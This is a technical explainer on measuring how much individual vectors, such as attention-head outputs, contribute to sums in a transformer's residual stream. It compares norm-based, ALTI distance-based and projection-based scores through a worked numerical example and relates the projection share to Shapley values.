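# Measuring how much one vector contributes to a sum inside a transformer

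## How a transformer adds up vectors

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's large language models. It represents text as vectors, or ordered lists of numbers, and much of its computation consists of adding vectors together. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these sums to work out which words and which parts of the network contributed to a result. Each vector in such a sum is a summand, and the total is the output vector. A summand's contribution is harder to measure than an item's share of a bill because vectors have directions as well as sizes, so two long vectors can add up to almost nothing.

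### Tokens and the residual stream

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the network looks up a learned vector called an embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token position to another, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately.

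Both blocks add to the vector they receive instead of overwriting it. If x is the vector at some position and F is the block's computation, the vector afterwards is x + F(x). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus everything earlier layers have added at that position. A vector stays in the total unless a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this.

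### What one attention head adds

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. BERT-base, a 2018 Google model used in much of this research, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. We consider one head and one position i that the head is about to update.

The head first computes attention weights. It multiplies the vector at position i by a learned matrix to get a query, and the vector x_j at each position j by a second learned matrix to get a key. It then computes a match score for each j from the query and that position's key. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights α_j lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In models that generate text, j covers only position i and the positions before it.

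A third learned matrix, W_V, turns each x_j into a value vector v_j = x_j W_V, which is much shorter than the residual stream's vectors (64 entries is common). The head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, and multiplies the result by its output matrix W_O, which brings it back to the residual stream's size:

y = (α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + … + α_n v_n) W_O

Matrix multiplication is linear, so multiplying a sum by W_O gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. The head's output is therefore also

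y = α_1 (v_1 W_O) + α_2 (v_2 W_O) + … + α_n (v_n W_O)

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, built their analysis of BERT on this rearrangement. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, call v_j W_O the projected value vector. Position j would add this vector to the residual stream through this head if it had an attention weight of 1. With weight α_j, it adds α_j v_j W_O, which is one summand.

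The attention weight alone is a poor guide to how much a token contributes to a head's output. Suppose a head puts weight 0.9 on a token whose projected value vector is (0.2, 0.1) and weight 0.1 on a token whose projected value vector is (4, 3). The summands are (0.18, 0.09) and (0.4, 0.3), so the second token supplies most of the output vector, (0.58, 0.39), with a tenth of the attention. Similarly, BERT's heads put large weights on the separator marker that ends each passage of text, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's projected value vectors tend to be short where its weights are high, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Attention weights also leave out the effect of the output matrix. As *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out, a score computed from attention weights alone is the same for two heads with identical attention weights,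 even if their output matrices send the values in different directions.

"Token j" is only loosely the source of a summand. After the first layer, x_j already contains information that earlier attention blocks brought in from other positions. Each vector in the sum comes from a position in the previous layer, and tracing it back to a word in the text takes further steps.

### From one head to the block

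In most code the heads do not look like separate terms. The program lays the heads' results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large matrix. If one cuts that matrix into blocks, one for each head, the product becomes a sum of separate head outputs. Substituting the formula for a single head gives the attention output at position i as a double sum, over heads h and positions j:

o = Σ_h Σ_j α_j^(h) x_j W_V^(h) W_O^(h)

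The sum that gives the new state of the residual stream includes the residual vector x_i from before the block ran and the biases, which are learned constants.

There is more than one way to count the biases. Kobayashi and colleagues include the bias of the value computation in each token's vector, while Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, gather all biases into a separate term. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head adds its value bias exactly once however it spreads its attention. Both conventions therefore give the same total and differ only in which vectors they assign the bias to. In BERT, the separate term, which also includes the mean shifts of normalization, made up as much as 23% of the final vector by Mickus and colleagues' measure.

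### Length, dot product and cosine

Four elementary quantities are enough to compare a summand with its sum.

The Euclidean length ||z|| is the ordinary length of an arrow, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For (3, 4) it is √(9 + 16) = 5. The Manhattan length, or L1 length, adds up the entries without their signs, so for (3, 4) it is 7. The two lengths can rank vectors differently because squaring gives more weight to large entries. For example, (5.5, 0) is longer than (3, 4) in Euclidean length (5.5 to 5) but shorter in Manhattan length (5.5 to 7). A few entries in trained transformers have unusually large values, which is why Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, preferred the Manhattan length. With either measure, the distance between two vectors is the length of their difference,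 so the Manhattan distance from (3, 4) to (1, 1) is 2 + 3 = 5.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, so (3, 4) · (2, 1) = 6 + 4 = 10. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles, as in (3, 4) · (4, −3) = 12 − 12 = 0.

Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both Euclidean lengths gives the cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions. For (3, 4) and (2, 1), the cosine is 10 / (5 × 2.24), or about 0.89. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it is exactly 1, although the second vector is twice as long.

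### What has to stay fixed

The decomposition into a sum of vectors is exact, but it treats some numbers as constants even though the network computed them from those same vectors.

Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which you run the model twice, recording the attention weights the first time and reusing them the second time. In a one-layer model with only attention blocks, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so its output is a sum of one term per token.

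Layer normalization needs the same treatment. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned gains and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean and applying the gains both distribute over a sum, but the division does not, because the standard deviation of the total depends on all the summands together. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) solve this in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* by dividing every summand by the standard deviation of the whole sum, which they treat as a given number. The normalized summands then add up to the true output, apart from the bias. Mickus and colleagues tracked the summands this way through all of BERT's layers and recovered the model's actual vectors to within 0.0000001.

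The original transformer and BERT normalize after each addition, so every layer rescales everything that earlier layers contributed. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), recent large models more often normalize a copy of the stream before each block and add the block's output to the unnormalized original. The stream then remains a plain sum, and the projected value vectors already include the normalization's divisor because the head computes them from the normalized copy.

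This approach does not work for MLP blocks, because each one applies a non-linear function to its input, and no single frozen number makes that function distribute over a sum. Mickus and colleagues tried replacing BERT's MLP blocks with linear maps fitted on almost 900,000 token vectors, but the best fits left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained. An MLP block's output is therefore usually kept as a single term in the residual sum.

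With the weights and divisors frozen, the sum accurately describes one forward pass, meaning one run of the network on one input. It can't be used to predict what the network would do with a different input. In the two-token head above, subtracting the first token's summand leaves (0.4, 0.3). But deleting the first token from the text and running the head again raises the remaining token's weight from 0.1 to 1, because softmax has only one token left to weight. The output is then (4, 3), ten times as long. In a full model, the layer normalization divisors would also change, and so would everything in later layers.

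In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze the same two quantities to trace how a language model computes an answer. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point. One prompt gave the name of an invented organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym, "N". The model supplied "DAG". The trace showed almost no influence from the word "National" on that answer. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affected where the model attended, which the trace leaves out because it holds attention fixed.

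The same problem occurs with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, an induction head can find this match only because a head in an earlier layer has written each token's predecessor into the vector from which the induction head computes its keys. The sum at the induction head's output shows the copied token's contribution but not the earlier head's effect on the attention weight.

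### Which sum to explain

"The output" can mean several things, and the choice can change the sign of a summand's contribution. Suppose a token adds (2, 0) to a head's output, making the total (2, 1). The dot product of these two vectors is 4, so the token contributes positively to the head's output. If the block's only other head outputs (−5, 1), the block's attention output is (−3, 2), and its dot product with the same summand is −6. Adding a residual vector of (10, 0) gives (7, 2), and the dot product becomes 14. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore define their measure twice, once against the output of a single head and once against the combined output of all heads in the block.

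For each position in BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues compared the length of everything that came from other positions with the length of everything that came from the position itself. The share from other positions averaged 85.2% in the attention output alone, 22.3% once the residual vector was included, and 18.8% with layer normalization as well. The share fell because the residual vector is much longer than what attention adds to it. Examining only the heads would therefore suggest that BERT mixes its tokens thoroughly at every layer, while measurements of the whole block suggest that it mixes them only a little.

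The broadest sum to measure against is the whole residual stream, which adds the embedding and the output of every head and MLP block. In models that normalize the input to each block, the stream vector's length grows with depth, so any one layer's share shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains.

Some of the newest models no longer keep a plain running total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a network with several parallel residual streams, which each layer mixes using matrices that depend on the input. In another design, Attention Residuals, each layer receives a softmax-weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs (*Depth Memory*, 2026). Kimi's announcement of its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 model lists Attention Residuals as one of two architectural updates on which the model is built. According to *Ablate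 and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to several. One can still write either design as a sum by also freezing the extra coefficients. With Attention Residuals, though, those coefficients differ from layer to layer, so an early layer's share depends on which later layer receives it.

Whichever sum we choose, each summand is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To rank tokens or heads, we need a single number for each summand that represents its share of the sum. The measures in use are the summand's length, its distance to the output vector, and its projection onto a chosen direction. These measures often give different results.

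## Three scores for one vector's share

The three main scores all start from a summand z and the output vector y and produce one number. They can disagree about which summand matters most, and a sum small enough to work out by hand shows how. Suppose an attention head reads four tokens, which add the vectors

a = (3, 1), b = (0, 5), c = (0, −4), d = (1, 0)

The output vector is y = a + b + c + d = (4, 2). Vectors b and c are the longest, but they point in opposite directions and their sum is only (0, 1). Vector a points in almost the same direction as y. Vector d is short and points in roughly the same direction as y.

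### The length of the vector

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the norm score in 2020. It uses the Euclidean length of the whole weighted vector, ||α_j v_j W_O||, instead of the attention weight alone. They justified it briefly, saying that the output is a sum in which "a larger vector contributes more to the output". They proposed it partly to explain a finding by Kevin Clark and colleagues that changing BERT's large attention weights on the separator marker had no effect on the words it predicted. Kobayashi and colleagues attributed this to the marker's short vectors.

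They made the same complaint about gradients, another common way to measure influence. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. If the output is k times x, its gradient with respect to x is k, whether x is large or small. Looking only at the gradient therefore leaves out the size of the input, just as looking only at the attention weight does. (They note that this example is linear, and that the comparison with real attention needs more work.)

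For the worked sum, the norm scores are:

- ||a|| = √(3² + 1²) = √10 = 3.16
- ||b|| = √(0² + 5²) = 5
- ||c|| = √(0² + (−4)²) = 4
- ||d|| = √(1² + 0²) = 1

The lengths add up to 13.16. Dividing each one by that total gives shares of 0.24 for a, 0.38 for b, 0.30 for c and 0.08 for d, so the order is b, c, a, d.

The 2020 paper mostly compared the lengths themselves. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues divided by a total of lengths to calculate the share that BERT's positions receive from other positions. Such a total equals the length of the output only when all the summed vectors point in the same direction. Here the four lengths add up to 13.16, while y has a length of only 4.47. So b's share of 0.38 means that b has 38% of the summands' combined length, not that 38% of y came from b.

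The norm score is still used. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) trace a model's answer back to words in the prompt by treating the layers as an electrical network. Their main version uses attention weights to set the strength of each connection, and they also tested a version based on value-vector lengths.

### The distance to the output

When Ferrando and colleagues introduced ALTI in 2022, they gave two reasons for replacing the norm score. First, a vector's length leaves out its direction, which matters because the summands in models like BERT point in many different directions, especially in the early layers. Second, a few outlier coordinates can skew Euclidean lengths.

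Ferrando and colleagues instead measured the Manhattan distance between each summand and the output vector. They assumed that a summand closer to the output contributes more, and tested this only indirectly, by checking whether the resulting scores identified words that mattered to the model's predictions.

A distance is small when the contribution is supposed to be large, so the score has to reverse it. ALTI subtracts the distance from the Manhattan length of y, replaces any negative result with zero (clipping), and divides by the total over all summands:

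distance score of z_j = max(0, ||y||_1 − ||y − z_j||_1) / Σ_k max(0, ||y||_1 − ||y − z_k||_1)

The Manhattan length of y is its distance from the zero vector. A summand therefore gets a positive score only if it is closer to y than the zero vector is. In the worked sum, this length is ||y||_1 = 4 + 2 = 6.

| Summand | y − z | Manhattan distance | 6 − distance | After clipping | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
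| a | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| b | (4, −3) | 7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | (4, 6) | 10 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| d | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The order is now a, d, and then b and c tied at zero. In the norm ranking, b and c were the top two and d was last.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried a version with Euclidean distances, which would score a at 0.78 and d at 0.22 here. Manhattan length, unlike Euclidean length, depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees leaves every Euclidean length and angle unchanged, so the norm shares stay the same, but the Manhattan distance score of a falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and that of d rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

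In the original method, each summand is the total that one token adds to a position through all the heads of a layer. The summand for the position's own token also includes the residual vector. The output y includes some biases that get no score of their own. ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) then multiplies the score tables of successive layers to trace each position back to the words in the text.

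*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses the same score without the multiplication. It defines the score for any sum y = z_1 + … + z_m and applies it to each token's vector in each head, to MLP outputs and to the residual vector. The program starts from the vector that the model uses for its prediction and works downwards, keeping only connections whose score exceeds a threshold. At 0.04, the threshold used for one example in GPT-2 Small, the program would keep a and d from the worked sum and drop b and c.

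### The projection onto the output

Mickus and colleagues wanted to know how much of BERT's vectors came from each of four sources: the input embedding, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the biases. They set two requirements for a measure. It had to depend on whether a term points in the same direction as the total, and on how large the term is relative to the total. Mickus and colleagues chose a dot product divided by a squared length:

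projection share of z_j = (z_j · y) / ||y||²

A perpendicular dropped from the tip of z_j meets the line through the origin and y at some point. The projection share is the distance from the origin to that point, divided by y's length, with a negative sign if the point is on the opposite side of the origin from y.

In the worked sum, ||y||² = 4² + 2² = 20, and the shares are:

- a: (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 14 / 20 = 0.70
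- b: (0 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 20 = 10 / 20 = 0.50
- c: (0 × 4 − 4 × 2) / 20 = −8 / 20 = −0.40
- d: (1 × 4 + 0 × 2) / 20 = 4 / 20 = 0.20

These shares add up to 1 without further normalization, as Mickus and colleagues prove. Dot products distribute over addition, so the sum of all the z_j · y is (z_1 + … + z_m) · y = y · y = ||y||². A single share can still be negative or greater than 1.

The order is a, b, d, c. Ignoring the signs puts c ahead of d, because c then counts as 0.40. This matters because Cunningham and Muça Cirone use signed shares to describe how tokens combine, but rank tokens by absolute value when they test the measure by deletion.

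| Summand | Norm share | Distance score | Projection share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 1) | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| b = (0, 5) | 0.38 | 0 | 0.50 |
| c = (0, −4) | 0.30 | 0 | −0.40 |
| d = (1, 0) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Order | b, c, a, d | a, d, then b and c tied | a, b, d, c |

The three methods disagree only because the summands point in different directions. If the summands were (1, 0.5) and (3, 1.5), which also add up to (4, 2) but both point the same way as y, all three methods would give 0.25 and 0.75.

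### Splitting the projection share into factors

The projection share combines size and direction in one number. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, measured the two separately in translation models, using the ratio of the summand's length to the output's length and the cosine between the two vectors. They reasoned that the length ratio is high for any long vector, whichever way it points, so they used the cosine to capture direction. They also tried the projection share and the Euclidean distance in preliminary experiments but left them out for simplicity.

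Multiplying their two measures gives the projection share. For b, the length ratio is 5 / 4.47 = 1.12 and the cosine is 0.45, which gives 0.50. For d, they are 0.22 and 0.89, which gives 0.20. Vectors with very different lengths and directions can have the same share. The vector (−4, 10) would also have a projection share of 0.20 with this output, although it is more than ten times as long as d and nearly at right angles to y.

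Cunningham and Muça Cirone proposed the projection share again in 2026, under the name contribution weights. They do not cite the 2022 paper by Mickus and colleagues, so they probably arrived at the formula independently. They apply it to individual tokens in an attention head, where each summand is an attention weight α_j times a projected value vector, written here as p_j. The share then has three factors:

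projection share = α_j × (||p_j|| / ||y||) × cos(p_j, y)

The factors are the attention weight, the relative norm and the cosine. The worked sum alone does not determine the first two, because halving a weight and doubling its vector gives the same summand. One possible set of weights is:

| Summand | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Relative norm | Cosine | Projection share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
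| a | 0.20 | (15, 5) | 3.54 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| b | 0.25 | (0, 20) | 4.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.50 | (0, −8) | 1.79 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| d | 0.05 | (20, 0) | 4.47 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

The first two factors multiplied together are the norm score divided by ||y||. Since ||y|| is the same for every token in a sum, only the cosine makes the projection ranking differ from the norm ranking. In this example, c receives half of the head's attention and is the only token with a negative share. Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe a token with a positive share as reinforcing the output and one with a negative share as opposing it. A share is near zero when the token's vector is nearly perpendicular to the output or its summand is very short.

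They also criticize the two older scores. They object to the norm score because lengths cannot show whether vectors reinforce or cancel each other. They make a similar objection to the distance score, and the worked sum supports it, since b and c both score zero even though b points partly with the output and c partly against it.

They also object that distances do not divide up the output linearly, so there is no principled way to normalize them. ALTI's scores add up to 1 only because the method divides the clipped values by their total. In the worked sum that total is 5, while the Manhattan length of y is 6.

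Cunningham and Muça Cirone, however, measure the ALTI distance from the projected value vector without its attention weight, whereas the original formula by Ferrando and colleagues uses the weighted vector. The difference can be large. In the table above, all four unweighted vectors are at least 14 from y in Manhattan distance, so all four would score zero after clipping. Both of Cunningham and Muça Cirone's objections still apply to the original formula.

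### Shares along other directions

The same calculation works for any direction u, not just y's own, as long as y · u is not zero. The shares (z_j · u) / (y · u) still add up to 1, for the same reason.

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) use shares of this kind to trace connections between parts of a model. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record how each component's output differs between them. They also work out a direction in the residual stream that a later head's keys use to tell the two answers apart. An earlier component's share is the dot product of its difference with that direction, divided by the same dot product for the whole residual stream. The share measures how much of the relevant signal reaching the later head came from that component.

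The choice of direction can change the ranking. With u = (0, 1), only the second coordinates count, and the shares in the worked sum become 0.5 for a, 2.5 for b, −2 for c and 0 for d, so b now ranks first. The shares also grow without limit as y · u approaches zero. When u = y, the denominator is ||y||², which is close to zero only if the output vector is very short.

### Taking one vector out of the sum

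Each score also describes how the output changes if one summand is removed. The interpretations below are derived from the definitions, not taken from the papers. "Removing" a vector here means subtracting it while everything else stays fixed.

Removing z_j from the sum moves the output from y to y − z_j, a distance of ||z_j||. The norm score is therefore how far the output moves when z_j is removed, regardless of direction. Removing b moves the output from (4, 2) to (4, −3), a distance of 5, which is further than removing any of the other three vectors would move it.

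The distance score, before clipping and normalization, is ||y||_1 − ||y − z_j||_1, which is how much the output's Manhattan length falls when z_j is removed. Removing a reduces the length from 6 to 2. Removing b increases it from 6 to 7, because b offsets most of c. Summands closer to y count as contributing more, and a summand is close to y when the others add up to very little. The score therefore depends as much on the rest of the sum as on the vector itself.

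The projection share is the fraction of the output's length that z_j contributes along the output's direction. Removing c leaves (4, 6), whose component along the original direction of y is 6.26, up from 4.47. The increase of 1.79 is 40% of 4.47, which matches c's share of −0.40.

Projection shares also predict the effect of small changes. If a shrinks by 1%, the length of the output falls by about 0.70%. If b shrinks by 1%, it falls by about 0.50%. But removing b altogether makes the output longer, from 4.47 to 5. To see why, expand the squared length of what remains after removing a vector z:

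||y − z||² = ||y||² − 2 z · y + ||z||²

Rearranging gives

||y||² − ||y − z||² = 2 z · y − ||z||²

For a, the left side is 20 − 2 = 18 and the right side is 28 − 10 = 18. For b, both sides are 20 − 25 = −5.

This identity links the three scores. The left side is the decrease in the output's squared Euclidean length, which is closely related to the unclipped distance score. The right side contains the dot product from the projection share and the square of the norm score. When z shrinks only slightly, the squared term is negligible and the projection share determines the result. When z is removed completely, the squared term counts in full. For b, the squared term is larger than twice the dot product, so removing b makes the output longer.

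Solving the identity for the dot product shows something else:

z · y = ½ [ ||z||² + (||y||² − ||y − z||²) ]

The first term in the brackets is the squared length of z alone, which is what z adds if it comes first in the sum. The second is the squared length z adds if it comes last. The dot product is the average of the two.

| Summand | Added first | Added last | Average (z · y) | Divided by 20 |
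|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 18 | 14 | 0.70 |
| b | 25 | −5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| c | 16 | −32 | −8 | −0.40 |
| d | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Total | 52 | −12 | 20 | 1 |

The squared norm score is thus what a vector adds when it comes first, and the Euclidean version of the distance score is what it adds when it comes last. Neither column adds up to the output's 20, but the average of the two columns does.

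Averaging over every order of the four vectors, instead of just these two positions, gives the same result. Each other vector comes before z in half of the orders, so on average z gets half of the squared length that comes from its interaction with that vector. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among the participants. Saurez and colleagues instead use Shapley values to divide a head's importance among its queries, keys and values.

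This is a good argument for the projection share if the aim is to divide up the output's squared length, but it does not show that squared length is the right quantity to divide. A later layer may respond strongly to a small change in one direction and hardly to a large change in another, and none of the three scores accounts for that.

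## Cancellation, negative contributions and overshoot

Most of the disagreement between the measures on the worked sum comes from b = (0, 5) and c = (0, −4), which nearly cancel. Together they add only (0, 1) to the output vector, y = (4, 2). They have the two highest norm scores, but their distance scores are both zero, and their projection shares are 0.50 and −0.40.

### Merging two vectors into one

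The number of summands is partly the analyst's choice, and this choice does not change the output vector. If b and c come from the same token through two different heads, the analyst can score them separately, or add them first and score the single vector (0, 1).

| Score | b | c | Scores of b and c added | Score of b + c as one vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Norm share | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
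| Distance score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Projection share | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only the projection share of the merged vector equals the sum of the separate shares. This holds for any grouping, such as word fragments into words or heads into layers, because dot products distribute over addition. Merging b and c also changes the other two scores for a, although a is still (3, 1). Its norm share rises from 0.24 to 0.61, and its distance score falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

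Merging vectors never increases the sum of their lengths, so a finer breakdown tends to make cancelling vectors look more important. The sum has no upper limit. For example, writing (0, 1) as (0, 101) + (0, −100) raises the total length from 1 to 201.

Existing methods differ in whether they combine vectors before scoring them. ALTI measures one distance for a token's total across all the heads of a layer, whereas Ferrando and Voita's later method scores each head's vector separately and then adds the scores. If b and c were one token's vectors from two heads, ALTI would give the token 0.17 and the later method would give it zero. Mickus and colleagues split BERT's vectors into four terms and measure them by projection shares, so breaking the attention term down by layer or head would give parts that still add up to the published figure.

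### The distance score, one coordinate at a time

Why b gets zero is easier to see one coordinate at a time. Before clipping, the distance score is a sum over coordinates:

||y||_1 − ||y − z||_1 = Σ_k (|y_k| − |y_k − z_k|)

Suppose y_k is positive. (If it is negative, reverse the signs of both y_k and z_k.) The term for coordinate k then depends on where z_k lies:

- If z_k is negative, the term is −|z_k|, so the whole entry counts against the summand.
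- If z_k is between 0 and y_k, the term is z_k, so the whole entry counts in its favor.
- If z_k is greater than y_k, the term is 2y_k − z_k. The entry counts in the summand's favor up to y_k, and every unit beyond that counts against it.

The excess beyond y_k is the overshoot. An entry twice as large as y_k contributes nothing, and a larger one contributes a negative amount. Writing s for the vector of signs of y, which is (1, 1) in the worked sum, we can combine the three cases:

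||y||_1 − ||y − z||_1 = z · s − 2 × overshoot, where overshoot = Σ_k max(0, s_k z_k − |y_k|)

| Summand | z · s | Overshoot | Unclipped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| b = (0, 5) | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| c = (0, −4) | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| d = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 0 |

For a summand that doesn't overshoot in any coordinate, the unclipped score is therefore its dot product with s, the vector of signs of y. Dividing this by ||y||_1, which equals y · s, gives the summand's projection share along s. For b this share would be 5/6, or 0.83, the highest of the four. b's unclipped score is negative only because b overshoots.

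Projecting onto the signs of y gives every coordinate equal weight, whereas projecting onto y itself weights each coordinate by the size of y's entry. The difference is large when one entry is an outlier. Suppose the output vector y has one entry of 30 and a hundred entries of 1, and one summand supplies the 30 while another supplies all the ones. The projection shares are 0.90 and 0.10, but the distance scores are 0.23 and 0.77. Ferrando and colleagues chose the Manhattan distance to keep outlier coordinates from dominating the score, and it does so in this example.

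The table also shows why ALTI needs clipping. The unclipped scores add up to ||y||_1 minus twice the total overshoot, which is 6 − 6 = 0, so we can't divide by their total. Once b and c are merged, nothing overshoots, and the unclipped scores (4, 1 and 1) add up to 6, the Manhattan length of y.

### Whether distances separate reinforcement from opposition

The unclipped score is positive for a and d and negative for c. Without overshoot, its sign shows whether the summand agrees, on balance, with the signs of the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's objection that distance metrics "cannot distinguish constructive from destructive contributions" is therefore too strong for this score.

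The objection applies to overshoot. Vector b has a projection share of 0.50 and the vector (−1, 0) has a projection share of −0.20, but both are at a Manhattan distance of 7 from y. Both therefore have an unclipped score of −1, even though b goes too far in the output's direction and (−1, 0) points against it.

A positive score can mislead too, unless all the coordinates of y are equal in size. For example, the vector (−1.5, 2) has an unclipped score of 0.5 against y = (4, 2), but its projection share is −0.10. This cannot happen with the Euclidean version of the score, because removing z reduces the output's Euclidean length only if 2 z · y is greater than ||z||², which requires a positive dot product.

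Clipping then changes both b's −1 and c's −4 to 0. ALTI always clips, so the objection is correct for any summand with a score of zero and mostly wrong for summands with positive scores.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone leave the attention weight out of their formula for the distance score, which makes the score look worse than it is. With a weight of 0.01, the unweighted vector is 100 times as long as the summand, so it is much more likely to overshoot. The unweighted vectors also don't add up to the output. They argue against the distance score from its definition alone, since their deletion experiments compare the projection share with attention weights and norm scores but not with the distance score.

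### Dependence on the axes

Overshoot also depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating the worked sum by 45 degrees and dropping a common factor of √2 gives

y = (2, 6), a = (2, 4), b = (−5, 5), c = (4, −4), d = (1, 1)

Now b doesn't overshoot, because its second entry is below 6. But c does, because its first entry is 4 and y's is only 2. The unclipped scores are 6 for a, 0 for b, −4 for c and 2 for d, so rotation changes the distance scores of a and d to 0.75 and 0.25.

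How much this matters depends on whether a model's axes mean anything. If the model's normalization treats all directions alike, one could rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the predictions would stay the same while the distance scores changed. But the outlier coordinates that led Ferrando and colleagues to use the Manhattan distance lie along particular axes of trained models. Those axes are therefore not arbitrary, and a score that limits the outliers' influence has to refer to those axes.

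### Squared length as the payoff of a game

Projection shares don't depend on the choice of axes, and the share of any group of vectors is the sum of its members' shares. Writing out the underlying Shapley value also shows how projection shares divide the cancellation between b and c.

Treat the summands as players, and let the payoff of any subset be the squared length of that subset's sum. When z_j joins a subset S, the payoff changes by

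||z_j||² + 2 Σ_{i in S} z_j · z_i

In the average over all joining orders, each other vector counts half the time, so the Shapley value is

||z_j||² + Σ_{i≠j} z_j · z_i = z_j · (z_1 + … + z_m) = z_j · y

*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proves the same result for the variance of an investment portfolio, with assets as the players and covariances in place of dot products. They note that the Shapley value usually takes a lot of computation, because n players can be ordered in n! ways, but for a sum of vectors one dot product per summand is enough.

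For b, the terms are 25 from its own squared length, 5 from a, −20 from c and 0 from d, which add up to 10. For c, they are 16 from its own squared length, −4 from a, −20 from b and 0 from d, which add up to −8. The cancellation between b and c lowers the squared length of the output by 40, and half of that reduction is counted in each vector's total. The total for c is negative because its own squared length of 16 is less than the 24 subtracted from it.

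Two vectors that cancel exactly can both have nonzero Shapley values. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example with four assets, three of which always move together while the fourth moves the opposite way. The opposing asset has a Shapley value of −2 and each of the others has a value of 2. It cancels exactly with any one of the others, so the pair has no variance, and their values sum to zero. The researchers interpret a negative value as a reward for hedging, because the asset offsets risk from the rest of the portfolio, but a negative share in a transformer is not good or bad in this way.

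In this game, a merged player's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' separate values, because the payoff is a squared length. This is not true of games in general. For example, take three summands of lengths 1, 2 and 3 at right angles to one another. With squared length as the payoff, the shortest vector gets 1 whether or not the other two merge. With plain length, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues calculate that merging the other two raises the shortest vector's value from 0.45 to 0.57. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) reports that no closed formula is known for the plain-length game.

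### Perpendicular vectors and short outputs

The projection share ignores the part of a summand that is perpendicular to the output. For example, b is the sum of (2, 1), which points along y, and (−2, 4), which is perpendicular to y. The perpendicular part is as long as y (4.47) and accounts for 20 of b's squared length of 25, but it adds nothing to b's share.

The perpendicular parts of the summands always cancel, since y has no component perpendicular to itself. This is a defense of ignoring them, but a single vector can matter a great deal to that cancellation. If (−2, 4) were a summand by itself, its projection share would be zero, although removing it would move the output by a distance of 4.47. In the Shapley calculation, its share of zero would be the average of two large effects with opposite signs, since it would add 20 to the squared length if it came first and subtract 20 if it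 came last.

A short output vector causes a different problem. Adding a fifth summand, f = (−3.9, −1.9), to the worked sum reduces y to (0.1, 0.1), with a squared length of 0.02. The projection shares become:

| Summand | Before adding f | After adding f |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 20 |
| b | 0.50 | 25 |
| c | −0.40 | −20 |
| d | 0.20 | 5 |
| f | none | −29 |

The shares still add up to 1, but a's share is now 20, or 2,000%. They are also very sensitive to small changes. If f were (−3.9, −2.1) instead, y would be (0.1, −0.1), and b's share would change from 25 to −25.

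The division by ||y||² causes these extremes. The dot product a · y falls from 14 to 0.4 when f is added to the sum. If the sum is exactly zero, its dot product with every summand is zero, however long the summands are, and the shares are undefined.

The distance score also fails here. The Manhattan length of the new output is only 0.2, and every summand is more than 0.2 away from the output, so clipping sets all five scores to zero and the final step divides zero by zero. The norm score still works, and a's share is 0.18.

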